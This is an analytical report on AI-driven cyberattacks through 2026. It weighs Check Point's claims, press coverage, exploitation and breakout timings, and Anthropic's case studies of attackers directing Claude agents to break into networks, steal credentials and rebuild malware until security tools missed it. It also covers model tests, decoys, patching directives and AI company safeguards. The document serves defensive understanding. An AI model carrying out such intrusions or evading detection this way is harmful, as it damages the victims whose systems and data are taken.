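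In its account of Mythos, the newspaper reported 10,000 "critical" vulnerabilities, but Check Point Research had called them "high- and critical-severity." Critical is the more serious rating, and Check Point Research did not say how many flaws received it, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown.

Mousicos (2026) gave the boldest version of the finding three days after the report was published, writing in *AI Is Running Cyber Attacks, Says Report* that AI had gone from assisting with attacks to "running entire operations". Most of the report's attack chapter, however, describes AI helping people write malware, forge emails or look for flaws.

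Nearly all these changes made AI seem more independent or more dangerous than the evidence suggested. But The Straits Times also restored some facts that the report leaves out. It said that the Chinese-linked group had succeeded in only a small number of cases and that humans had reviewed Claude's output. It also said that Claude had asked the attacker in Mexico for proof of authorisation, while the report mentions only an initial refusal. The full article gave a better idea of the human role than Check Point's press release did.

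### Two percentages that measure different things

The Straits Times reported that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the Chinese-linked campaign and about three-quarters in Mexico. The Mexico figure comes from Gambit, which the newspaper did not name, and does not appear in Check Point's report. Comparing the two figures does not establish that the Chinese-linked group automated more of its attack, or that automation declined between the two cases.

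| | 80 to 90 percent | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Chinese-linked campaign | Mexican breach |
| Who calculated it | Anthropic | Gambit |
| Evidence | Anthropic's records of how the group used Claude | Files from the attacker's servers |
| Share of what | Tactical work | Remote commands on victims' computers |
| What the remainder is | Human work | Commands that Claude Code did not generate |

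Tactical work is broader than running commands, since it also includes looking for vulnerabilities and sorting stolen data. Check Point Research applied the percentage only to tactical work, as did VentureBeat, which wrote "tactical operations". The newspaper applied it to "the operation", much as Anthropic had done in its shorter announcement.

Gambit's figure covers only commands that ran on computers the attacker had already compromised. It leaves out the 2,597 reports that GPT-4.1 wrote. An ordinary program, rather than a person, could have sent some of the remaining quarter of the commands.

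A single intrusion could produce both percentages. Suppose 1,000 commands run on Harrow's computers. Claude generates 750 of them, and a script that the attacker wrote years ago sends the other 250. AI systems spend nine hours on the intrusion, including time sorting the stolen files, and the attacker spends one hour. AI's share is 75 percent of the commands and 90 percent of the working time.

Anthropic's figure may measure time, but the company has not said which unit it used. Without a common unit, the two percentages can't show which attacker relied more on AI. The number of human decisions at each stage would be a better comparison, but Anthropic estimated only critical decisions, while Gambit counted every typed instruction.

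### Check Point's interest, and what outsiders can check

Check Point sells protection against the attacks it describes. Six pages of the report present the company's products, and Streefland tells heads of security that they can succeed with the report's insights and "the suggested Check Point products". Security companies often publish research partly to attract customers, but the claims that help sell something still deserve a close look.

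The claim about speed is the clearest example. In the product chapter, Check Point Research wrote that security teams working at human speed could not keep up and that protection against AI-powered attacks required a prevention system built on advanced AI, then introduced its own. This argument depends on attacks being too fast for people, which Check Point asserts in the attack chapter but does not measure. The Mexican case also suggests cheaper remedies, such as installing updates.

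The product chapter also claims, with even less support, that information the attacker already had made every targeted attack in the report more precise, and that much of this information had leaked through employees' everyday AI tools. That would connect the workplace figures to the intrusions and give customers a reason to buy software that monitors prompts. But the attack chapter does not show that the attackers in Mexico, the Chinese-linked group or anyone else used information from employees' prompts.

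The research chapters do link to their sources, so readers can check the attack chapter against the original investigations. The chapter is mostly accurate. Check Point Research reproduced Gambit's counts correctly, wrote that Claude had "reportedly" done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and noted that the lack of indicators in Anthropic's disclosure had limited independent verification. In May it had written more bluntly that independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason.

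The report was less careful elsewhere. It repeated Sysdig's mistaken timing of the database theft and presented the breach of all nine Mexican agencies as settled, although SC Media reported that the tax authority and the electoral institute had dismissed the claim. It also stated that the attacker's own mistake had exposed AI's role in Mexico, "as with the other cases in this chapter", but Anthropic discovered the Chinese-linked campaign through its own monitoring.

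Readers also can't use the report's links to check evidence that the original investigators kept private. They can confirm that Check Point Research quoted Anthropic's percentage correctly, but not that the percentage is right. The workplace figures, which come from telemetry, are even harder to check because Check Point Research did not publish the number of prompts or organisations in its sample, or explain how its software decided that a prompt was high-risk. Its commercial interest therefore matters more for those figures than for the two Claude Code cases, where it was reporting other people's findings.

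No independent assessment of the whole report appears to have been published by December 2026. Help Net Security and Lagonsin's *AI now drives live cyber attacks, Check Point says* (2026) summarised the findings without testing them. Outsiders had examined some of the underlying cases before July, as Trend Micro did with the Mexican breach, and CSIS had disputed how representative VoidLink and the Chinese-linked campaign were.

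## July to December 2026: later evidence on speed, autonomy and skill

Check Point's claim that AI does in minutes what took a skilled attacker hours or days combines three claims: attacks take less time, they need less human direction, and the attacker needs less skill. These changes don't always occur together. For example, a worm can cross a network in seconds without human direction, but writing it may have taken an expert. Between July and December 2026, investigators published substantial evidence that attackers were handing whole stages of intrusions to AI. The evidence on time was more mixed than headlines suggested, and the evidence on skill was limited.

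Security companies also time different parts of an attack. Suppose the maker of Harrow Freight's booking software discloses a vulnerability on Monday. An attacker uses it to enter the web server at 12:00 p.m. on Thursday, reaches a second computer at 12:30 p.m. and starts copying the payroll at 2:00 p.m. The attack took three days from disclosure to use, 30 minutes from initial access to lateral movement, and two hours from initial access to exfiltration. AI could shorten any one of these intervals without changing the others.

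### From disclosure to use

In May, Check Point Research described a vulnerability that attackers had used within 12 hours of its announcement, but only inferred that AI had helped. A campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, is better evidence. PaperCut's maker confirmed in late August that attackers were exploiting two vulnerabilities, and released emergency fixes. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports that one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's server in under four hours.

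AI's role is documented in this case. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* reports that AI agents helped to develop, test and use the exploits. Files on the attacker's exposed servers record the work from the first research through failures, code changes and repeated attempts, according to Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*. Nobody timed a human expert on the same task, but four hours is short for writing an exploit, testing it and finding a victim.

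It is harder to say how typical this was. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports that Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report put the median time from a vulnerability's discovery to its "weaponization" at under 24 hours. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, found a median of 80 days. The two companies probably measured different things. A flaw is weaponised once someone has written a working exploit, even if nobody uses it in an attack for months, whereas VulnCheck counted from publication to the first evidence of an attack. Blake does not say which vulnerabilities Microsoft included.

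VulnCheck's median fell by a third from its 2025 level of 120 days, but the number of very early attacks hardly changed. Attackers exploited about 200 new vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The share they exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent. The median fell because attackers exploited more vulnerabilities in the second, third and fourth months after publication, which has little to do with exploits written in hours.

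A month is still less time than most organisations take to install fixes. Verizon had found a median of 43 days, so many would have been exposed to those 200 vulnerabilities when the attacks began.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) also recorded 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the half-year, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in the same period. The figure was 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025. It fell because disclosures grew faster than exploitation. Compared with the previous six months, published vulnerabilities rose 45 percent and exploited ones rose 10 percent. Defenders therefore faced slightly more exploited flaws and had many more announcements to read.

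Google's figures show a sharper rise in attacks, though from a much smaller count.

| | VulnCheck | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to June 2026 | January to August 2026 |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 495 | 141 |
| Compared with those disclosed | 1.4 percent | 0.23 percent |
| Trend | Up 10 percent on the previous six months | From 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month |

The totals probably differ mostly because VulnCheck draws on many more reports, including those from companies that monitor attacks on small website add-ons. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) notes that Google's 141 exceeded the 127 Google recorded in all of 2025.

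Most of the increase Google reported came from "n-days", flaws that are already public when attackers use them. "Zero-days", which attackers use before the flaw is public, rose from 8 a month to 11. Subtracting these from the monthly totals leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. AI would help most with n-days, since a model can compare a program before and after a fix and work out what the fix repaired. Google's researchers said only that it was "possible" that attackers were using AI this way.

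They also warned that a single attack campaign or a software maker's release schedule can move such small monthly counts, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that zero-day attacks jumped to 22 in August, which could be the start of a trend or one bad month. In the second quarter, Rapid7, another security company, counted twice as many serious disclosures as a year earlier, but the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities stayed at about 40.

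A rush of attacks after a flaw is announced does not show that AI was involved. After security companies disclosed critical flaws on 21 October in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, the web security firm Cloudflare saw millions of hacking attempts. Chee (2026) notes in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* that it is unclear whether these attempts used AI. Google has also complained of a flood of AI-written exploits that do not work, according to Help Net Security, so some of the apparent activity around a new flaw is noise.

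AI has therefore very likely cut the time a capable attacker needs to write some exploits, and the PaperCut campaign is direct evidence of this. Attackers still do not exploit the great majority of vulnerabilities, and they typically take weeks or months to exploit the rest.

### From initial access to lateral movement

Security companies call this interval "breakout time". CrowdStrike's 2026 report put the average at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘This is an AI arms race’*. Business Standard's *AI-powered cyberattacks are rising* gives the 2021 average as 98 minutes. ReliaQuest, another security company, measured an average of 34 minutes in 2025, 29 percent less than the year before, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

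CrowdStrike's and ReliaQuest's figures agree closely. CrowdStrike described its figure as a 65 percent increase in speed over one year, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024, and ReliaQuest's percentage implies the same. The two firms have different customers, so such similar results are unlikely to be a coincidence.

AI probably doesn't account for the whole change. Attackers saved 69 minutes between 2021 and 2025, about 50 of them by 2024. In March 2025, according to Anthropic's Jacob Klein, attackers were still copying text out of a chatbot and pasting it into their own tools. Coding agents therefore can't explain the fall up to 2024, because attackers weren't yet using them. They may explain part of the later fall, because the average dropped by about 40 percent in 2025, compared with about 21 percent a year over the previous three years.

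That has other explanations too. CrowdStrike itself noted that intrusions now run through trusted accounts and cloud services, where an attacker with a working password can log in to the next system. Microsoft wrote that the core failure in protecting accounts was an old one, too much standing access, and that most of what its testers exploited there had nothing to do with AI. If Harrow's web server holds an administrator's password that also opens the payroll machine, a person can get from one to the other in a minute without AI.

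Attackers also have more reason to hurry, because they now have less time to explore a network before they are likely to be detected. TechTarget reports that the median time between a break-in and its detection fell from 416 days about 15 years ago to 11 days in 2024. Some of that drop comes from better monitoring, and some from ransomware attacks, which victims discover when they receive the ransom demand.

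The CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest averages don't isolate the effect of AI because they combine intrusions that used agents with ones that did not. To measure that effect, the companies would have to compare intrusions that used agents with similar ones from the same year that did not. The 27-second record doesn't isolate it either, since a prepared script can be just as fast.

### From initial access to exfiltration

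Unit 42 reviewed more than 750 incidents from 2025 and found that the time attackers took to exfiltrate data had dropped from 285 minutes the year before to 72, according to BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*. But *Fight back faster* (2026), from the trade publication CIO.com, says "as little as 72 minutes". The safer reading is that 72 minutes describes a fast attack rather than a typical one.

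ReliaQuest's figure for exfiltration has a similar problem. TechTarget reports it as six minutes, down from four hours in 2024. If attackers needed 34 minutes on average to reach a second computer, they are unlikely to have typically finished stealing data within six minutes of entry. Either six minutes was the fastest case, or ReliaQuest started counting later in the attack.

| Interval | 2025 | Earlier | Measured by |
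|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access to lateral movement | 29 minutes (average) | 98 minutes in 2021 | CrowdStrike |
| Initial access to lateral movement | 34 minutes (average) | About 48 minutes in 2024 | ReliaQuest |
| Initial access to exfiltration | 72 minutes (probably a fast case) | 285 minutes in 2024 | Unit 42 |
| Exfiltration | 6 minutes (starting point unclear) | 4 hours in 2024 | ReliaQuest |

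All of these describe attacks in 2025, before most of the AI-run intrusions that investigators have documented. The broadest statement about 2026 is in Microsoft's report of 1 October, which found that AI had shortened the work of finding passwords, moving through a network and copying data from days to minutes (Coker, 2026, in *Microsoft*). The finding closely resembles Check Point's sentence and has the same weakness, because Coker gives no sample or measurement behind it. Attackers were already taking less than two hours on average to move through a network in 2021, so "days" is an odd starting point for that step. The figure makes more sense if Microsoft meant the whole sequence, or slow and careful espionage.

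Individual cases from 2026 are more informative. Unit 42 investigated a ransomware attack in which the attacker used AI agents to break into a company. The agents mapped the internal network, searched the company's code for passwords, took over administrator accounts and got into its cloud systems, all in less than 10 hours. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* estimates that human operators would have needed about two weeks.

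The ratio depends on what "two weeks" means. Ten eight-hour working days come to 80 hours, which would make the agents about eight times faster. Two weeks around the clock come to 336 hours, which would make them about 34 times faster. Unit 42 compares the attack with the work of several teams, so the agents would have saved proportionally more labour than time. Its investigators know how long such work takes, but they were estimating, as Gambit was in the Mexican case.

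Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 has similar timings. One group of criminals broke into an enterprise software company and stole its data in bulk within hours. In another intrusion, the group started with one stolen developer's token, a digital key that lets a program log in, and had full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment about three hours later. CyberInsider reports that, in a case from the second quarter of 2026, Google found that AI agents had helped an attacker scan for weaknesses and collect passwords from a compromised cloud system in under six hours.

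These AI-run intrusions took longer than the 29 and 72 minutes in the table, but those figures measure only the time until the attacker reached a second computer or stole the first file. Unit 42's ten hours covers an attack that used more than 50 of the techniques in the MITRE catalogue. The agents' advantage was how much they did before anyone stopped them. This evidence suggests that AI does some single steps in minutes and whole intrusions in hours. That is a large change if the same work used to take weeks, an estimate that rests on expert judgement.

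The PaperCut case has the best timings for a single step, which was gaining domain administrator rights. These give control over all the Windows computers that an organisation manages together. Where the agents gained these rights, they did so between 5 and 144 minutes after entry, and at an American high school it took them seven minutes. The attacker also compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds, but hundreds of agents were working at once, so each break-in may have taken much longer than the average of just over two seconds suggests.

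### What the agents did alone

Anthropic's September report is the fullest account of how attackers divided the work between people and AI. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic assessed how much Claude helped attackers work faster, reach more victims and get further into their systems. It did not measure how the same attackers performed without AI, so its statements that a campaign would once have needed a whole team are estimates. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases and that they are not typical misuse.

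The clearest example involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into an online software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, or roughly one set a minute. Anthropic concluded that AI agents had done nearly all the work.

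The operators often gave Claude only a general goal, such as finding out what data a stolen password gave access to. Claude then examined the environment, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and continued until it had finished. In the Chinese-linked campaign of 2025, by comparison, people had approved each move to the next stage.

A Russian-speaking criminal used a similar arrangement to attack AI companies. After succeeding against one vendor, the attacker repeated the method against about 30 companies in four days, making small changes for each. Agents also worked without supervision to find and exploit weaknesses in websites. The attacker's stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but more than a dozen attempts all failed.

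In a Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic links to the group known as Midnight Blizzard, AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Scheduled programs renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files with no human involved, but a person still chose each target. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

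Across its cases, Anthropic found that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them. They chose targets, reviewed results and worked out how to make money from what they had stolen. Between these decisions, agents could run for hours or days against several victims. Most of the cases were supervised intrusions with unattended stages, and those stages had become longer since 2025.

Anthropic adds that more autonomy does not mean more harm. In several of the most serious compromises, a human directed every step. News stories that treat "autonomous" as a measure of danger can therefore mislead. An attacker who personally guides Claude to a hospital's records can do far more damage than an agent that moves through a hundred unimportant servers on its own.

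Investigators who had no access to Anthropic's logs found the same division of work. Unit 42 concluded that the attacker in its ransomware case set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, while agents carried them out. GreyNoise, the security company that analysed the PaperCut campaign, says the attacker used hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Clubic reports that this attacker still set the goals and decided what to do with each compromised network. In several networks, nothing happened for days because the attacker had not given further instructions.

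Those idle networks show that much still depended on one person, although each victim needed little of that person's time. If the attacker spent 40 hours directing the agents, which is only an illustrative guess, each of the 395 victims took about six minutes of human attention on average. A person who once had to work through Harrow's network by hand could now attack several hundred companies at once and check on Harrow when an agent reported something interesting.

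The agents did not always follow instructions. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, mostly in the former Soviet region, but GreyNoise found victims in several of them, including Russia and Kazakhstan. With less supervision, the attacker reached more victims but had less control over who they were. A group that wants to stay unnoticed, or to avoid provoking a particular government, therefore has a reason to keep a person involved even when the technology no longer requires one.

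Several governments and companies reported attacks with still less human direction. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed what it called a near-autonomous attack in July 2026. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that over about four days, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. Microsoft cited JadePuffer, another operation from July, as a sign that attackers were moving to fully autonomous attacks. In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

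Five is a small number for a whole country, but it includes only attacks that somebody recognised. It also differs from Anthropic's evidence, because a national authority that hears from victims depends less on which AI company the attacker used.

Help Net Security reports that several groups, from ordinary criminals to suspected Chinese spies, used free AI agent software written for penetration testers. The FBI warned that attackers had used one such program, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Klein had described building the framework as the hardest part of the 2025 campaign, but a year later attackers could download one.

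Google noted that the attackers "trade stealth for velocity". An agent that tries many things quickly leaves more traces than a patient human. Google expected agents to leave fewer traces as the software and the models improved. The unattended break-ins it disclosed in November suggest that human involvement was already falling, at least for initial access.

### Tests of what AI can do

Investigators of real intrusions mostly see the ones that at least partly succeeded, so they can't tell how often AI fails. Testers can measure this in a controlled test because they know how many attempts each model made and what there was to find.

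In August 2026, the cybersecurity company Ensign InfoSecurity published a test in which 10 leading AI models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, were given a system to attack. All 10 got in, which Ensign called a "trivial task". Chee reports that at least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently.

The word "consistently" matters because a model that succeeds once in three attempts has the ability but is not reliable. A company that sells an automated testing service would find that success rate unacceptable, but a criminal with several hundred possible victims might not mind it.

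Horizon3, another security company, tested how often AI models fall for decoys. A decoy might be a file of false passwords, left on a server at Harrow where no employee has any reason to open it. If someone tries one of the passwords, Harrow's security staff get an alert. In the research, published in June, 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for human hackers. Some, including very advanced models, did so more than 90 percent of the time.

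Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, attributed this to the models' training. They are trained on public reports about past attacks, in which a password file is usually real, and on little about how actual companies arrange their networks. A person who has worked in such networks may suspect that the same file is fake.

The relative difference grows quickly if an intruder meets several decoys. Suppose Harrow plants three, and the chance of avoiding each is the one Horizon3 found, independent of the others. A human would avoid all three about 25 percent of the time (0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63), and an AI model about 1 percent of the time. Real decoys would not be independent, since a model that sees through one may see through the others, so 1 percent is probably too low. Even so, an attacker who leaves an agent alone is at a large disadvantage.

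Antani's further claim that well-placed decoys and a quick response could make AI attackers "completely obsolete" seems too strong. Antani also conceded that a capable attacker might recognise the deception, and an attacker who knows about Horizon3's results can warn the agent or check suspicious files themselves. The response also has to be fast. At the American high school in the PaperCut campaign, a security team that read its alerts every 15 minutes could have found that the agents already controlled every computer.

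Researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions ran a longer test. They put an AI agent, built on a freely available model, into a virtual company network and let it find weaknesses and plan its own attacks. It took control of nearly 70 percent of the computers and servers in about a week, Business Standard reports. That is impressive for a model that anyone can run without a provider watching, but it took days rather than minutes. The virtual network also had no employees to notice the attack, so a real attacker might have less time.

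### Whether attackers need less skill

These tests measure the AI's skill, while Check Point's claim is about the attacker. Testing that claim directly would mean giving beginners and experts the same network to attack, with and without AI, and comparing how far each group got. A model that can enter a system unaided reduces what a beginner must know to get that far. Ensign's result suggests that the beginner might then get stuck, because someone has to notice and correct the mistakes models make at the stages where they are unreliable.

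Anthropic makes a bolder claim in its September report, that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best example is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Working alone with stolen access to Claude, the activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The activist used a previously unknown flaw in website software, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine for looking up people affiliated with one political movement.

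One person did all this, which is strong evidence that Claude let the activist work at a larger scale. It is weaker evidence that Claude raised the activist's skill, because Anthropic does not say what the activist could do before. The activist may well have been a good programmer already, having designed a scanner, managed a group of agents and recognised a new flaw that Claude helped to find.

The same doubt applies to a Chinese-speaking espionage group that Anthropic traced to Changsha. The group targeted about 50 organisations and used AI to search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, but they were studying computer engineering and one had interned at a security company, so they are poor examples of what a beginner can do.

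Chee describes a contrary case, in which criminals with limited knowledge of programming used AI to create EvilTokens, a paid service that helped other criminals plan phishing emails. It affected 10,000 organisations in 120 countries within six months, before Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September. AI seems to have supplied a skill that its creators lacked. But EvilTokens was a tool for deceiving people, and programming is a different skill from finding a way through an unfamiliar network.

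The most convincing evidence that attackers need less skill may be Anthropic's brief remark about the ShinyHunters affiliates. Anthropic says that very often the operator may not have understood the victim's systems and left the details to Claude. Obscure software used to protect some organisations by accident, because few attackers had ever seen it. If Harrow runs a 20-year-old freight program that only three people in the company understand, a model can read the manual in seconds.

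That reduces what an attacker must know, but other requirements remain. Unit 42 describes the person behind the ten-hour intrusion as someone who understands how to deploy AI agents effectively. Such an attacker has to divide the work, notice when an agent is going wrong and decide what is worth stealing. The FortiGate attacker that AWS described had limited skill and used AI to break into weak networks, but gave up on well-defended ones. By late 2026, AI had probably made mediocre attackers considerably more productive, but the evidence that it had done the same for complete beginners was much weaker.

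### Why attackers used AI where it was unreliable

Ensign found that AI was weakest after the break-in. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts had found attackers using Claude slightly more for work at that stage, and its September cases include many intrusions in which agents moved through networks and copied data. The findings are compatible because Ensign's is about how often the models succeed, while Anthropic's are about what attackers asked them to do.

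The PaperCut campaign shows how both can be true at once. GreyNoise counted how far the agents got.

| Result | Victims | Share of the 395 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised a PaperCut server | 395 | 100 percent |
| Collected login details | 280 | 71 percent |
| Took secrets from Windows or the wider domain | 147 | 37 percent |
| Gained domain administrator rights | 12 | 3 percent |

The agents did worse at each later stage, much as Ensign's test would predict. The attacker still gained full control of 12 organisations' Windows networks while giving each very little attention. A 3 percent success rate would be poor for a human specialist, but 12 networks may be a good result for an attacker whose agents cost little to run.

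The 3 percent may understate the agents' ability, because the attacker left some networks untouched after the first break-in. With more instructions, the agents might have taken over more of them.

Repetition also helps within a single network. If an agent succeeds at lateral movement in one attempt out of three, and each attempt is independent, it has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The University of Toronto's agent had a week to keep trying. In a real network, failed attempts can expose the agent, since every wrong password may trigger an alert and opening a decoy reveals the intrusion. Persistence therefore works best against victims who aren't monitoring their networks.

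A human can also make up for the model's weaknesses. The attacker in the Mexican breach kept interrupting Claude to correct it, while Ensign's models had no such help. Most of the intrusions in Anthropic's report were supervised to some degree, so they are evidence of what a person and a model can do together.

Apart from one case of illicit copying, the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than the more capable Fable or Mythos models, which had additional safeguards. The weakness that Ensign measured in August may not last, and attackers were already getting useful work out of AI despite it.

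## June to December 2026: what governments, AI companies and defenders did

By the summer of 2026, several governments were pressing organisations to install security fixes within days or even hours. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) set the shortest target in guidance published on 25 May, which allowed 12 hours to fix or contain flaws that attackers were already exploiting on internet-facing and "crown-jewel" (most valuable) systems. Other flaws had targets of one to five days. Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* describes the 12 hours as "indicative", which is closer to advice than to the order its headline implies.

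The word "contain" makes the target easier to meet. Where no fix exists, CERT-In advised organisations to isolate the system, restrict access to it or switch off the affected feature (The Hacker News, 2026). Harrow Freight, the fictional haulage company, could comply by taking its booking website offline, though it would lose bookings until the fix arrived.

The American measure has more force. On 10 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets a timetable for patching flaws that all federal agencies must follow (CISA, 2026). For each flaw, an agency must check whether outsiders can reach the vulnerable system, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, and how much control the attacker would gain. According to Federal News Network's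 *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), a flaw that meets at least three of these criteria gets a three-day deadline. The least urgent flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade.

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must also check whether an attacker has already used it, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The check is needed because a fix does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Inside Privacy's summary of the recommended timetable says staff should save the evidence and install critical fixes within 24 hours of CISA listing the flaw. Within 72 hours, they should have a report on whether anyone got in, moved to other machines or copied data.

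The directive binds federal civilian agencies, and contractors only if their contracts require it. It also affects some private companies through FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services. FedRAMP (2026) made matching rules mandatory for cloud providers from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. After that, it will revoke the certification of any provider that has not complied.

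On 22 June the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that the most advanced AI models will transform both attack and defence within months. The agencies urged leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can access critical systems, and rehearse their response to a breach. They conceded that none of this advice was new, and they gave no data to support the predicted timing.

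| Measure | Shortest deadline | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In guidance, 25 May | 12 hours | No |
| US directive BOD 26-04, 10 June | 3 days | Yes, for federal civilian agencies |
| Five Eyes statement, 22 June | None | No |

### Whether organisations can meet the deadlines

The American timetable takes effect on 7 December 2026, so no record exists yet of how well agencies meet it. CISA bases its argument that they can meet it mainly on discussions with a few agencies and an analysis of one. At that agency, about 1 percent of vulnerabilities would have needed a fix within three days, and more than 60 percent could have waited for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because agencies would be able to meet that deadline.

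One agency's experience is weak evidence of what more than a hundred agencies can do. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, was "dubious" that so many agencies could work at that pace, and expected three-day deadlines to be frequent. Mondaq's legal analysis, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no fix or that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

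Past patching records support the sceptics. Butera and a colleague cited Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time for a full fix was 43 days, about 14 times CISA's three-day deadline and 86 times CERT-In's 12-hour deadline. However, most of those organisations had no such deadline. Federal agencies already had two to three weeks on average, so the change for them is smaller.

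An early test came in October, after security companies disclosed the PHP flaws on the 21st. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the 27th that agencies had two more days. An agency that used all the time allowed would have been exposed for eight days, while attackers made millions of attempts. Fixing a flaw within three days would stop most attackers, who take weeks or months to exploit a new one, but not one as fast as the PaperCut attacker, who needed less than four hours.

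### Singapore's response

Singapore acted before the Five Eyes warning. On 15 April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) told organisations that the newest models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and write an exploit from months to hours. David Koh, then the agency's chief executive, also wrote an open letter to the boards of companies that run critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *CSA* reports that the agency asked the boards to commission a formal review of their companies' defences, covering industrial systems as well as office networks.

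Koh retired on 1 July. In an interview later that month, reported in CNA's *AI cyberattacks mean we can't defend ourselves the same way as before* (2026), Koh argued that earlier methods of defence were no longer enough. The letter had already explained why. Companies had designed their controls and response plans around assumptions about how attackers work, and AI had made several of those assumptions doubtful. Finding flaws had become faster and cheaper, scams were more personal, and attackers were exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure.

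Suppose Harrow installs fixes once a month and reviews its security alerts every Monday. That schedule was tolerable when attackers needed weeks to write an exploit and days to find the payroll. If both now take hours, Harrow will learn of the theft after the data has gone, even though its defences are no worse than before. Koh's argument is persuasive about pace but weaker as a case for entirely new kinds of defence, and the agency's own guidelines still recommend installing fixes and watching networks for unusual behaviour.

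Officials differed on how sudden the change was. Koh wrote that AI had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" in a month, while Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament it was a "continuum rather than a step change". If one exceptional model is the problem, restricting it would delay the threat considerably, but Tan expected freely available models to reach similar capabilities within months.

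In October, at least three members of Singapore's parliament asked about AI agents after learning that one had hacked an Australian government system in June, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). On 13 October, Senior Minister K Shanmugam presented a strategy to make the country's cyber defences as fast as its attackers. CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026) reports that the government plans to use the best AI models available to it.

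### What AI companies can do

An AI company can stop an attacker in ways that a government or a victim can't. It can ban the attacker's account, as Anthropic did after both Claude Code cases, but usually only after some harm has been done. It can also filter requests and answers for signs of misuse, which may stop an attack earlier.

By September, Anthropic had caught no attackers using Fable or Mythos, the models with additional safeguards. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic could only report the misuse it noticed and attackers had not had Fable for long. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that in June, days after launching Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic suspended access to it and to Mythos 5 to comply with a US national security order.

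A third approach is to give only vetted users access to the most capable models. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos was the first model it tested to complete a 32-step simulated break-in to a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Defenders could use such a model to find their own weaknesses before an attacker did.

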